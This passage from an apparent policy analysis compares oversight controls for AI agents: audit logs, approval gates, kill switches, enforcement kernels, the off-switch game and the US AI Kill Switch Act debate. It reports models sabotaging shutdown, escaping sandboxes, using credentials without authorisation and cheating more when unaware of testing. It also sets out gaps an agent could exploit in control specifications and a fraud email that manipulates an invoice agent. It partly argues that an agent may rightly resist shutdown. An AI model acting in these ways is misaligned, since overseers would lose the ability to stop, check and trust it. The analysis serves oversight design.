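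Microsoft's specification, like AIGA, links log entries by hashes, and it treats the whole chain as compromised if one hash is bad. But auditing is on by default and can be disabled for individual sessions, whereas AIGA has a fixed rule that logging cannot stop. Microsoft's specification also makes it optional to send a hash to an outside store, where the operator could not change it secretly.

### Approval before the action

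The oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* mostly concern people who watch a system and correct it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Article 14 requires human confirmation before an action only for remote biometric identification. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

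DIN's draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approval before an action, but its part on biometrics includes a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications. Another clause covers systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which would presumably include many agents that act within milliseconds.

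The Berkeley Profile recommends checkpoints at which an agent pauses for human review after a certain time without supervision, after a certain number of calls to other software, or when it requests something outside its scope. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises these checkpoints as retrospective, because the agent may already have made the consequential decisions by the time a threshold triggers the pause. The essay promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, in which a person must authorise specified actions before the agent carries them out.

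The objection holds for thresholds based on counts. If the invoice agent pauses after every fifty calls to the bank, it may have made fifty payments by then. The objection is weaker for requests outside the agent's scope, because a kernel can hold such a request before it is carried out. The essay also argues that agents do not work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could go, but its own approval gate needs such steps, which an enforcement kernel provides in practice.

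Microsoft's specification borrows the idea of privilege rings from operating systems. Every agent has a ring, and every action requires one:

| Ring | Actions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes to the supervising software's own settings | A human engineer as witness |
| 1 | Irreversible actions | A trust score above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 2 | Reversible actions | A trust score above 0.60 |
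| 3 | Reading only | Nothing; unknown agents start here |

The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and combines an agent's reputation with factors in its environment. For the invoice agent, looking up a purchase order would be a ring 3 action, and an irreversible bank transfer would need ring 1. The specification requires a human witness only for ring 0, which covers the controls themselves, so the transfer depends on the trust score and doesn't need a person's approval.

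In some cases, a lower score is also enough. An agent with a score of 0.85 can enter ring 1 temporarily if it has a sponsor's attestation. This access lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. The required ring also depends on whether the action is labeled as reversible. If someone labels the bank transfer as fully reversible, an agent with a score of 0.61 can make it.

For actions like the supplier payment, Zagarella offers a more useful scale. Depending on the risk, the agent acts alone, drafts the action and waits for a person to confirm it, or remains blocked until a person authorises it. Under an optional feedback rule, one failed check immediately raises the required level of oversight, and only a sustained run of passes lowers it again.

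The draft gives two conflicting versions of that feedback rule. Another passage ties the increase to the share of recent checks that the agent has passed. After one failure in a hundred, the first passage requires stricter oversight, but the second might not, since a 99% pass rate could still be above the threshold. Zagarella also leaves the method of calculating risk to each deployment and allows it to be proprietary, so an operator could follow the draft and rate nearly everything as low-risk.

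Sato adds a check in which the agent declares what it intends to do and the component compares that declaration with what happened. If the invoice agent declares a payment to one supplier and the money goes to another, the session may not continue until the human escalation process has resolved the mismatch. The check could prevent further misdirected payments, but it cannot recover the first one.

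### Stopping the agent

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit. DIN's draft has clauses on the reaction timeframe and the transition to a safe state.

The Berkeley Profile recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent agents from circumventing either. Few other texts explicitly recommend such safeguards. To support including them, the Profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

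Stanford Law School mainly criticizes the Profile for treating shutdown as an event rather than a system. Suppose the invoice agent has passed half of its payments and a key to the bank account to a second agent. Shutting down the first agent would not stop the second. The rival catalogue therefore adds ways to reverse changes, isolate the agent, contain the messages between agents, and cap spending before anyone needs the switch.

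The criticism is fair, and the additions would help. The essay also objects that the Profile does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would remain effective against an agent that tries to work around it. The essay's own description of a kill switch, which offers "immediate stop capability" with a record of the agent's state and an immutable log, does not explain this either.

Under Microsoft's rules, the kill switch works through a callback, which is code that someone must register in advance to end a particular agent. If no callback exists, if it raises an error, or if it takes longer than the default five seconds, the system records that the agent was not terminated. That record is accurate and useful, but the agent may still be running.

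The next step makes this worse, because the software must remove the agent from the kill switch's register after any attempt, successful or not. Unless someone registers the agent again, a second press would presumably fail too, since there would be no callback to run. The specification would be safer if it required the software to keep an agent on the register until its termination was certain.

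Before a kill, the software should also try to hand unfinished steps to a substitute agent, if there is one. This makes sense when an agent has crashed, but if the finance manager is stopping the invoice agent because it is about to pay a fraudster, the substitute could complete the payment. Temporary quarantine might have been an alternative, but Microsoft acknowledges that its reference implementation records quarantines without enforcing them.

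Howlett's draft defines three levels of stop. "Suspend" pauses an agent and preserves its state, "terminate" ends its session and cancels unsettled payments, and "halt" ends everything at once without an orderly shutdown. Each can apply to one agent or to everything under the issuer's authority. A halt also blocks new agents from starting within its scope, which partly addresses the problem of delegated work.

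Joining Howlett's system is voluntary, so the draft also provides for agents that ignore an order. Every registered agent carries a signed badge that the authority can revoke. Once it is revoked, participating services refuse the agent's requests and the payment system freezes its unsettled payments, but the agent may keep running in isolation. For the invoice agent, revocation would be nearly as good as a stop if the bank takes part. It would do little to prevent an agent from causing harm on the machine where it runs.

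### Whether the agent can prevent it

Under *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that a system has built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. Recitals are part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not impose duties. The German engineering association VDE nevertheless tells providers that they "must" build in constraints the system cannot override, which is stronger than anything in Article 14, the Act's article on human oversight.

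VDE may still be right in practice. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and a stop button that the system can disable is hardly effective. A court could use the recital to reach that conclusion. But a provider could reply that the legislators considered the stronger wording and kept it out of the article. Until a court or a harmonised standard settles this, providers of high-risk agents cannot be sure what the law requires.

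The technical texts are clearer, but not all of their requirements are firm. Zagarella writes that an action must not be able to bypass the check, but also describes the check as background to a record format and "not a mandated enforcement architecture". Sato's rule is firm at levels 2 and 3, where the component runs apart from the agent, but weak at level 1. Howlett bars AI processes from the whole control system and requires that system to run in a separate trust domain, so an agent may see the results of decisions but never holds the keys behind them.

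Microsoft forbids agents to change the supervising software's settings through the standard interface, whatever their trust score. But by default, agents in ring 1, the most trusted, have unrestricted access to the file system, where those settings and the audit records may be stored. Other rules in the same specification limit each agent to its own session's files and any others it has explicit permission to read. Unless those rules override the ring's permissions, ring 1 agents may be able to alter the software that supervises them, and the design would not meet Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

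The table sets the texts side by side. Its Berkeley row follows Stanford Law School's account of the Profile.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Kernel | Logging | Approval | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Law; duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only in the preamble, "where appropriate" | System must be able to record events automatically | Two people, for remote biometric identification | Stop function, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
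| CEN draft on logging | Draft; publication forecast for May 2027 | Outside its scope | Longer retention for irreversible harm; clause on log protection | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| DIN edition of the oversight draft | Draft; German comments closed in October 2026 | Clause on blocking unreviewed biometric results | Outside its main scope | Review, alerts or monitoring | Transition to a safe state |
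| Berkeley Profile | Voluntary guidance | Least privilege; safeguards against circumventing shutdown | Not discussed in Stanford's account | Checkpoints at set thresholds | Automatic, with manual shutdown as a last resort |
| Microsoft | Draft specification | Settings closed to agents through the standard interface | Hash chain; can be off | Human witness for ring 0 only | Kill switch that may fail to terminate the agent |
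| Sato | Internet-Draft; expiry date 24 November 2026 | Library, isolated process or attested hardware | No one may suppress records | Human escalation, in a companion draft | Termination decision, in a companion draft |
| Zagarella | Internet-Draft; expires 25 February 2027 | Check that actions must not bypass | Should record the risk, the requirement and the outcome | Up to blocking until a person authorises | None |
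| Howlett | Internet-Draft; expires 10 December 2026 | Control system closed to AI processes | Signed ledger | Depends on each authority's rules | Suspend, terminate or halt |

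## The case for mandatory controls and the case against

A company can already choose to put its own agent behind an enforcement kernel. The dispute is over whether a law or standard should require every company to do so. Most opponents of such a rule also want limits on agents, but they disagree with its supporters about which limits belong in law and who should control the kill switch.

### Safety without the agent's cooperation

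Aylward assumes that an agent's abilities may exceed what its designers expect, and that a sophisticated agent may try to evade oversight. A control that depends on the agent's cooperation will then fail when people need it, so the control has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. This argument holds even if agents are rarely hostile, as long as developers cannot reliably tell in advance which ones will cooperate.

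*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the same idea much further. Today's training methods make bad behaviour less likely but don't rule it out, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider that inadequate against an adversary that searches for the remaining gaps. They would rely on mathematical proof, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write a specification of what a program must never do. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, but may never write the checker that verifies the proof. The hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof. A proof can be extremely hard to find but takes little computation to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for mathematical proofs. Anderson's size condition applies here too, because people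 have to trust only the checker, which is short enough to read. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so even a hostile AI could supply it.

The same check could apply to single actions. Before the bank connection opens, the invoice agent might have to prove that a payment stays within its limit and goes to an approved account. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept such proofs even from a model that nobody understands, although they would rather replace deployed neural networks with verified conventional software. AIGA would change less, because it leaves the model as it is and adds controls around it.

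The claim that proof is the only safe path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a capable enough adversary may find it. But engineers usually know only that nobody has found a proof yet. The theorem gives them a reason to prefer proved systems, but an unproved system can still be safe, because the shortest proof of its safety may be too long for anyone to find.

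### The off-switch game

A well-designed agent might leave its off switch alone of its own accord. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when it would. The paper responds to an older worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it may resist even if it places no value on its own survival.

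The game has one agent and one human. The agent's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options have these values:

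- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A human who always judges correctly blocks an action exactly when it would do harm, so an agent that defers keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

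The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident or the human becomes less reliable. In the table below, the human is wrong equally often about good and bad actions.

| Agent's belief about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 20% of the time | Defer, human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 at 60%, −20 at 40% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
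| +10 at 90%, −20 at 10% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and does worse by deferring if the human makes any mistakes. The agent that is 90% confident would defer to a human who never errs, but would act alone if the human erred in a fifth of cases. The least confident agent keeps deferring until the human's error rate reaches about 43%, after which its best option is to switch itself off.

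Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favorable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, the human might wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one, where much more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4 to the least confident agent. The pattern is the same, and the agent is sometimes right to keep people from switching it off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, for instance, should not let the child turn it off.

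They conclude that developers should build agents that are suitably unsure of what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this with a proof that, if the human's rationality is limited, an agent will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But an agent that is too unsure of its user's wishes isn't much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness becomes steeper as the agent has more actions to choose from.

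The same numbers can also be used to support fixed controls, because the agent decides whether to defer using its own estimates of how good the action is and how good the human's judgement is, and it may be wrong about both. Suppose the agent that is 90% confident faces true odds of 60 to 40, and the human errs 20% of the time. The agent acts at once, expecting a payoff of 7, but its average payoff is −2. Deferring would have averaged 3.2.

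If the designer removes the option of acting without permission, this agent loses 0.2 when its confidence is justified (6.8 instead of 7) and gains 5.2 when it is not. Removing the option is therefore better on average if the agent is overconfident in this way more than about one time in 27. This low threshold explains much of the appeal of a switch the agent cannot reach.

However, the case for a fixed switch weakens quickly as the person holding it makes more mistakes. If that person errs 40% of the time, the loss and the gain are both 2.4, so removing the option is worthwhile only if the agent is overconfident more than half the time.

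The game also assumes, generously, that the agent's goal is to serve the human's interests. An agent with some other goal has no reason to treat being switched off as useful advice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-meaning agent may have a reason to interfere. If it can learn from other sources what people want, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. Both possibilities strengthen the case for a control that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

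### Inspection and competition

An unchanging kernel is also easier to inspect than an agent. Inspectors can examine its code once and afterwards check that the hash still matches. Tests of an agent go out of date sooner, because its behaviour can change with new tasks and tools. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find this weakness throughout the EU's AI Act, which relies on systems staying much as they were when they were first deployed. They doubt that kill switches will work well on agents, but their finding gives supporters of mandates a reason to keep one part of the system unchanged for inspectors to check.

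Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it may sell a medicine, except that hardware would enforce the rule automatically. But people would still have to agree on the specification, and under a less ambitious mandate someone would have to read the kernel. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 and paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, offered research engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

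Aylward argues that ungoverned agents cost less to run. For example, one vendor of invoice agents might pay for a kernel, secure hardware and people to review large payments, while another skips all three and charges less. Customers can see the price but not the quality of the controls. If an agent pays out someone else's money, part of the loss falls on a person who chose neither vendor. The careful vendor therefore loses business, and a rule that binds both removes its disadvantage. Aylward concludes that governance must be "economically attractive, technically unavoidable, and legally enforceable".

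Tegmark and Omohundro see the same problem among AI laboratories, each of which gains by pressing ahead even if all would be better off holding back. They add that people can download some models and run them anywhere, whatever the laboratories promise. They therefore want the check built into the chips.

### The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), they argue that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions, and that powerful systems can behave dangerously or resist people who try to intervene. They say no rule currently requires the developers of these systems to keep a working way to stop them, so Congress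 should create one before a crisis forces it to.

The sponsors rely on two incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, the US Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The sponsors say it used the law "awkwardly".

The first incident raises the question of whether developers can stop their own systems, and the second whether the government has a proper power to order a stop. A person can accept that every developer should have a switch and still object to letting a cabinet secretary use it. Several objections to the bill apply mainly to the government's power. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the poll is better evidence of the bill's prospects than of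 whether the switch would work.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". On this view, developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers from those who can't. This is hard to reconcile with Aylward's economic argument. If good controls win customers, vendors will install them without a law, and if controls lose customers, they hold developers back. Both can be right if buyers value a working switch but can't tell which vendors have one. A mandate backed by inspections would then give buyers information that the market does not provide.

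### Restricting the action and leaving the agent free

A third position starts from the same distrust of the agent but would control much less of what it does. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would let an agent plan and reason freely but withhold the authority to carry out designated high-risk actions. This approach is based on how institutions treat doctors, judges and financial officers. For example, doctors reason without being monitored, but a pharmacy will not dispense a controlled drug without a valid prescription.

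Salfeld-Nebgen's first premise is that harm comes from an AI's actions. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. The second premise is that the facts that make an action right or wrong often lie outside the agent. For example, only an outside record shows that the supplier closed in March. On this argument, the system should require independent evidence at the moment of action and refuse to act if that evidence is missing.

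The invoice agent would never hold the bank credentials. It could read bills, compare prices and draft payments, but a separate system would send the money once the required evidence was in place. Even a manipulated or badly mistaken agent could not bypass that system to make a payment.

This is still a fixed control in Anderson's sense, because the agent must not be able to alter the system that holds the credentials. Salfeld-Nebgen and Aylward disagree about how much the control should cover. AIGA's kernel intercepts every file change and new process, and in the higher tiers the agent must also report on its own reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen would control only the actions that an organisation had designated as high-risk.

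The lighter approach suits agents whose dangerous actions are few and easy to list. Otherwise, somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, and Salfeld-Nebgen leaves that to each organisation. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the check. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes this and notes that human institutions have the same weakness, since a doctor can write a valid prescription for a bad purpose. Collecting evidence from several sources takes time, which may be acceptable for a $40,000 transfer but not for a thousand small ones.

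### Objections to a fixed mandate

Gardhouse and colleagues object that someone must specify an automatic kill switch's triggers in advance. Agents are valuable partly because they can handle situations that nobody foresaw, and no trigger exists for those situations. Returning an agent to an earlier state requires that state to be safe, and there may be no safe state once the agent has sent money or published a document. The "stop" button in the AI Act thus presupposes that people can follow what an agent is doing as it happens and that halting it is technically feasible.

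The objection applies more strongly to automatic shutdown than to manual shutdown, because a person with a button doesn't need a list of triggers. But the person must notice the problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed or pass tasks to other agents. They add that thorough oversight may take so many resources that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

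A second group of critics worries that shutting down an AI system could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen write that "good science fiction makes for bad policy" in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The headline's claim is plausible where many organisations depend on one model. If ten thousand companies and a few hospitals run agents on the same model, and one agent misbehaves, switching off the model stops them all. The faulty agent might have cost one company $50,000, while the shutdown interrupts payroll, deliveries and patient records across these organisations.

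A recent order had effects far beyond its target. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce told Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

Supporters can answer that a switch need not be so blunt. The bill's sponsors propose slowing or suspending a system as well as shutting it down, and cancelling one agent's credentials harms nobody else. This is a good answer for a company that stops its own agent, but a weaker one for a government that can act only on the model, because it may be unable to identify one bad agent among thousands of good ones.

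The third objection is that whoever can stop a system that millions of people use can also threaten to stop it for reasons unrelated to safety. After the June order, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described the ability to switch off a deployed system "at once and unilaterally" as a new instrument of state power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

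Thieves and hostile states might also try to use a kill switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill with a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the authorities a way in. The worry is that attackers could also use that kind of access, in this case to turn off the agents that run critical infrastructure.

Some supporters of strict controls share these fears. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that small groups with the power to cause catastrophe become targets, and that an advanced AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They propose writing the conditions for dangerous actions into secure hardware, leaving less to anyone's discretion. Aylward would send hard cases to a human board. Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Aylward on mandatory controls, but not on whether leaving the final decision to a person makes the system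 safer.

Transformer's essay also points out that an export control works only on something kept in one place. Within days of the June order, two Chinese laboratories released capable models that anyone could download. A national kill switch has the same limit. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), a report on the UK government's refusal to adopt one, quotes a version of this objection. Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that chips are harder to copy than models, but controls on chips would work only if nearly every maker of powerful chips took part.

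The most ordinary objection to mandatory controls is their cost, which small companies may feel first. If certification, secure hardware and on-call reviewers cost a vendor $500,000 a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $10 billion. Large firms are also better placed to shape the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues note that industry supplies most members of the committee that writes the EU's AI standards, while academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part.

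How strong this objection is depends on the mandate. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says it would apply to the largest developers, which would spare small ones. AIGA's tiers depend on the agent's risk, so a two-person company that builds a risky agent would face the same requirements as a large one. A small vendor can rent secure hardware from a cloud provider, which Aylward accepts for T2, but it would still need certification and someone available to respond when the system holds a payment at night.

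Finally, a mandatory kill switch may persuade people that they are safe when they aren't. Wintermeier's *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think* argues that the metaphor is seductive and hides how the models work and how they get out of control. Switching off an agent may not stop its copies, the tasks it has delegated or payments already in progress.

Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system to design it for human oversight and tell the deployer which oversight measures to take, but as placing no clear duty on the deployer to take them. A stop button could therefore be described in the manual but never connected. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

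Jane Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that kill switches are obsolete but containment still works. Containment could be as simple as giving the invoice agent an account that never holds more than one day's payments. The company could then lose no more than that in a day, however late anyone used the switch. But it would still need the switch to stop the agent from emptying the account again the next day. The risk of false assurance is also a better argument for compulsory drills than for having no switch. A company that had to stop its agent twice a year in front of an inspector would soon learn whether its switch worked.

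### Five questions in dispute

Supporters and opponents give different answers to five questions:

1. **What can a kernel enforce?** Aylward's case needs dangerous actions that a small program can recognise. A payment limit is easy to check, but a fact held only in an outside record is harder.
2. **What does a log prove?** The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want companies to preserve records so that others can learn from failures. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the causes of an incident to be spread across models, tools and companies, so that one agent's log, however secure, may hold only part of the story.
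3. **Does human approval catch bad actions?** In the off-switch game, a reviewer who errs 20% of the time is well worth having, and one who errs 40% of the time barely helps the least confident agent. Real error rates matter more here than the principle that a human should decide.
4. **Does a stop come in time?** A switch can prevent only the harm that would occur after somebody notices the problem and the order takes effect. If most of the damage happens in the first few seconds, limits set beforehand will do more good.
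5. **Who may order a stop?** The operator knows the system best but loses money by halting it. A government can act when the operator won't, though it may act too broadly or for the wrong reasons.

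## What a non-modifiable kernel can and cannot enforce

An enforcement kernel takes work to build and slows down everything the agent does. Companies could do without one if they could trust the model to stay within its limits on its own, and the newest models come much closer to that than earlier ones did.

### Whether the control has to sit outside the model

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tests what its Claude models do when the sandbox is deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

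*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs such a test. Testers give the model a routine task and leave something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. The test includes 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some tasks imply urgency, but the testers never give the model permission to leave the sandbox.

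Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but went on to unauthorised use in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission.

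These numbers give some support to training models well rather than building kernels, since the rate of outside use fell to about a twelfth without a kernel. But 3.1% is still high for an agent with a bank connection. If the invoice agent came across 200 such openings in a year, it would use about six of them. The real rate is surely lower, because Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt models, and 杨 notes Anthropic's warning against reading the results as real-world probabilities.

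There is also some doubt about what the tests measured. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower finding from Anthropic, that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the effect makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

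One small outside experiment suggests that Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated on the task in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment.

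If the effect carried over in full to the sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 would behave about five times worse when it didn't suspect a test, and its 3.1% rate would become about 15%. That would still be less than half the rate for Mythos 5, so the improvement is probably real, but the 3.1% figure isn't a sound basis for setting a payment limit. A model this suspicious might also treat its real work as a test and behave well there, but a company can't count on that, since months of genuine invoices look different from a test.

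A kernel with a payment limit blocks any payment above it, whatever the model believes about its situation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure, which training has reduced, and the damage a failure could do, which grows with the agent's access. The company similarly tries to cap that damage by controlling the agent's environment.

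Controls placed outside the model, where they belong, can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, three of them disclosed in July, in which models got into other organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a kernel with no security flaws can enforce only some kinds of rules. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which ones for monitors that check a program's actions one at a time and can halt the program before the next action. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

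Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets two conditions:

- One can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a run breaks the rule, it does so at some definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can put it right.

Let a run be a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if, for every run that breaks it, there is a number *n* such that every run beginning with the same steps *s*₁ to *sₙ* also breaks it. The term doesn't imply that the rule makes anyone safer.

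The second condition is needed because, if a violation never becomes definite, then at every step the run could still turn out to be lawful. A monitor must then either risk halting a lawful run or let unlawful runs continue.

Here is how three plausible rules for the invoice agent fare:

| Rule | When a violation becomes definite | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment over $1,000 without an approval token | When the agent submits the payment with no token | Yes |
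| Every supplier is eventually paid | Never, because the company could still pay tomorrow | No |
| No secret influences this email | Never within a single run | No |

Kernels are good at enforcing rules like the payment rule, including rules that depend on past payments. A limit of $1,000 per payment does not stop a stream of $990 payments to one fraudster, but the kernel can keep a running total for each supplier and enforce a limit of $5,000 a day. Five payments of $990 come to $4,950, so the kernel blocks the sixth. The violation still occurs at a definite step, so Schneider's conditions hold.

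"Every supplier is eventually paid" fails the second condition, because a supplier who has waited 90 days may still be paid on day 91. Halting the agent would make things worse, since then nobody gets paid. Adding a deadline helps only partly. "Every supplier is paid within 30 days" has a definite moment of violation, but a monitor that can only halt the agent can't prevent a missed deadline and can at most raise an alarm.

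Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress or insert actions. An enforcement kernel already suppresses actions when it refuses one payment and lets the agent carry on. If it also inserted actions, it would pay overdue bills itself. It would then need a way to distinguish genuine bills from fake ones, and would soon become a second invoice agent, too large for anyone to check completely.

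The email rule fails for a different reason. Schneider's monitor observes only one run of the agent, and a single run cannot show whether a secret influenced an email. Suppose the invoice agent has read a confidential bid of $41,000 from one supplier and emails a competitor to ask whether it could do the job for $40,500. The email does not contain the secret. To find out whether the secret influenced it, one would have to run the agent again with a different bid, say $60,000, and see whether the email changed.

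Engineers get around this by enforcing a stricter rule instead. The rule might bar an agent from emailing anyone outside the company once it has opened a confidential bid. A kernel can enforce that because sending an email is a specific action. But the rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a note telling a supplier that its invoice has arrived. It would block very few of these if the company could cleanly separate the two jobs, giving confidential bids to one agent and correspondence to another.

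Kernels can still be useful despite the theorem, since many of the worst things an agent can do are definite steps, like sending money or deleting a database. But the theorem does mean that monitoring alone couldn't satisfy a law requiring a kernel to guarantee good outcomes or to keep secrets from having any influence.

### A permitted action with a harmful purpose

An enforceable rule can still allow the wrong action. Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice agent, posing as a regular supplier whose bank account has changed. The agent updates the account number and asks to pay the supplier's genuine bill of $800. The amount is under the limit, the supplier is on the approved list and the purchase order matches, so the kernel approves the payment and the money goes to the fraudster.

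Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. Nothing in the agent's request reveals the trick, because the agent is asking in good faith. A misaligned agent that hid a bad purpose behind a permitted request would get the same result.

In their paper on the Unfireable Safety Kernel, Dobrin and Chmiel say the kernel does not prevent attempts to manipulate the model. It governs actions, but it does not filter what the model writes or stop hostile text from influencing the model.

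A company can often have the kernel check facts instead of judging an action's purpose. For example, the kernel could refuse any payment to a changed account until a person has confirmed the change by calling the number already on file. It could also hold the first payment to a new account for three days. Neither rule requires the kernel to detect fraud. Honest suppliers who change banks have to wait a little, which most companies would accept.

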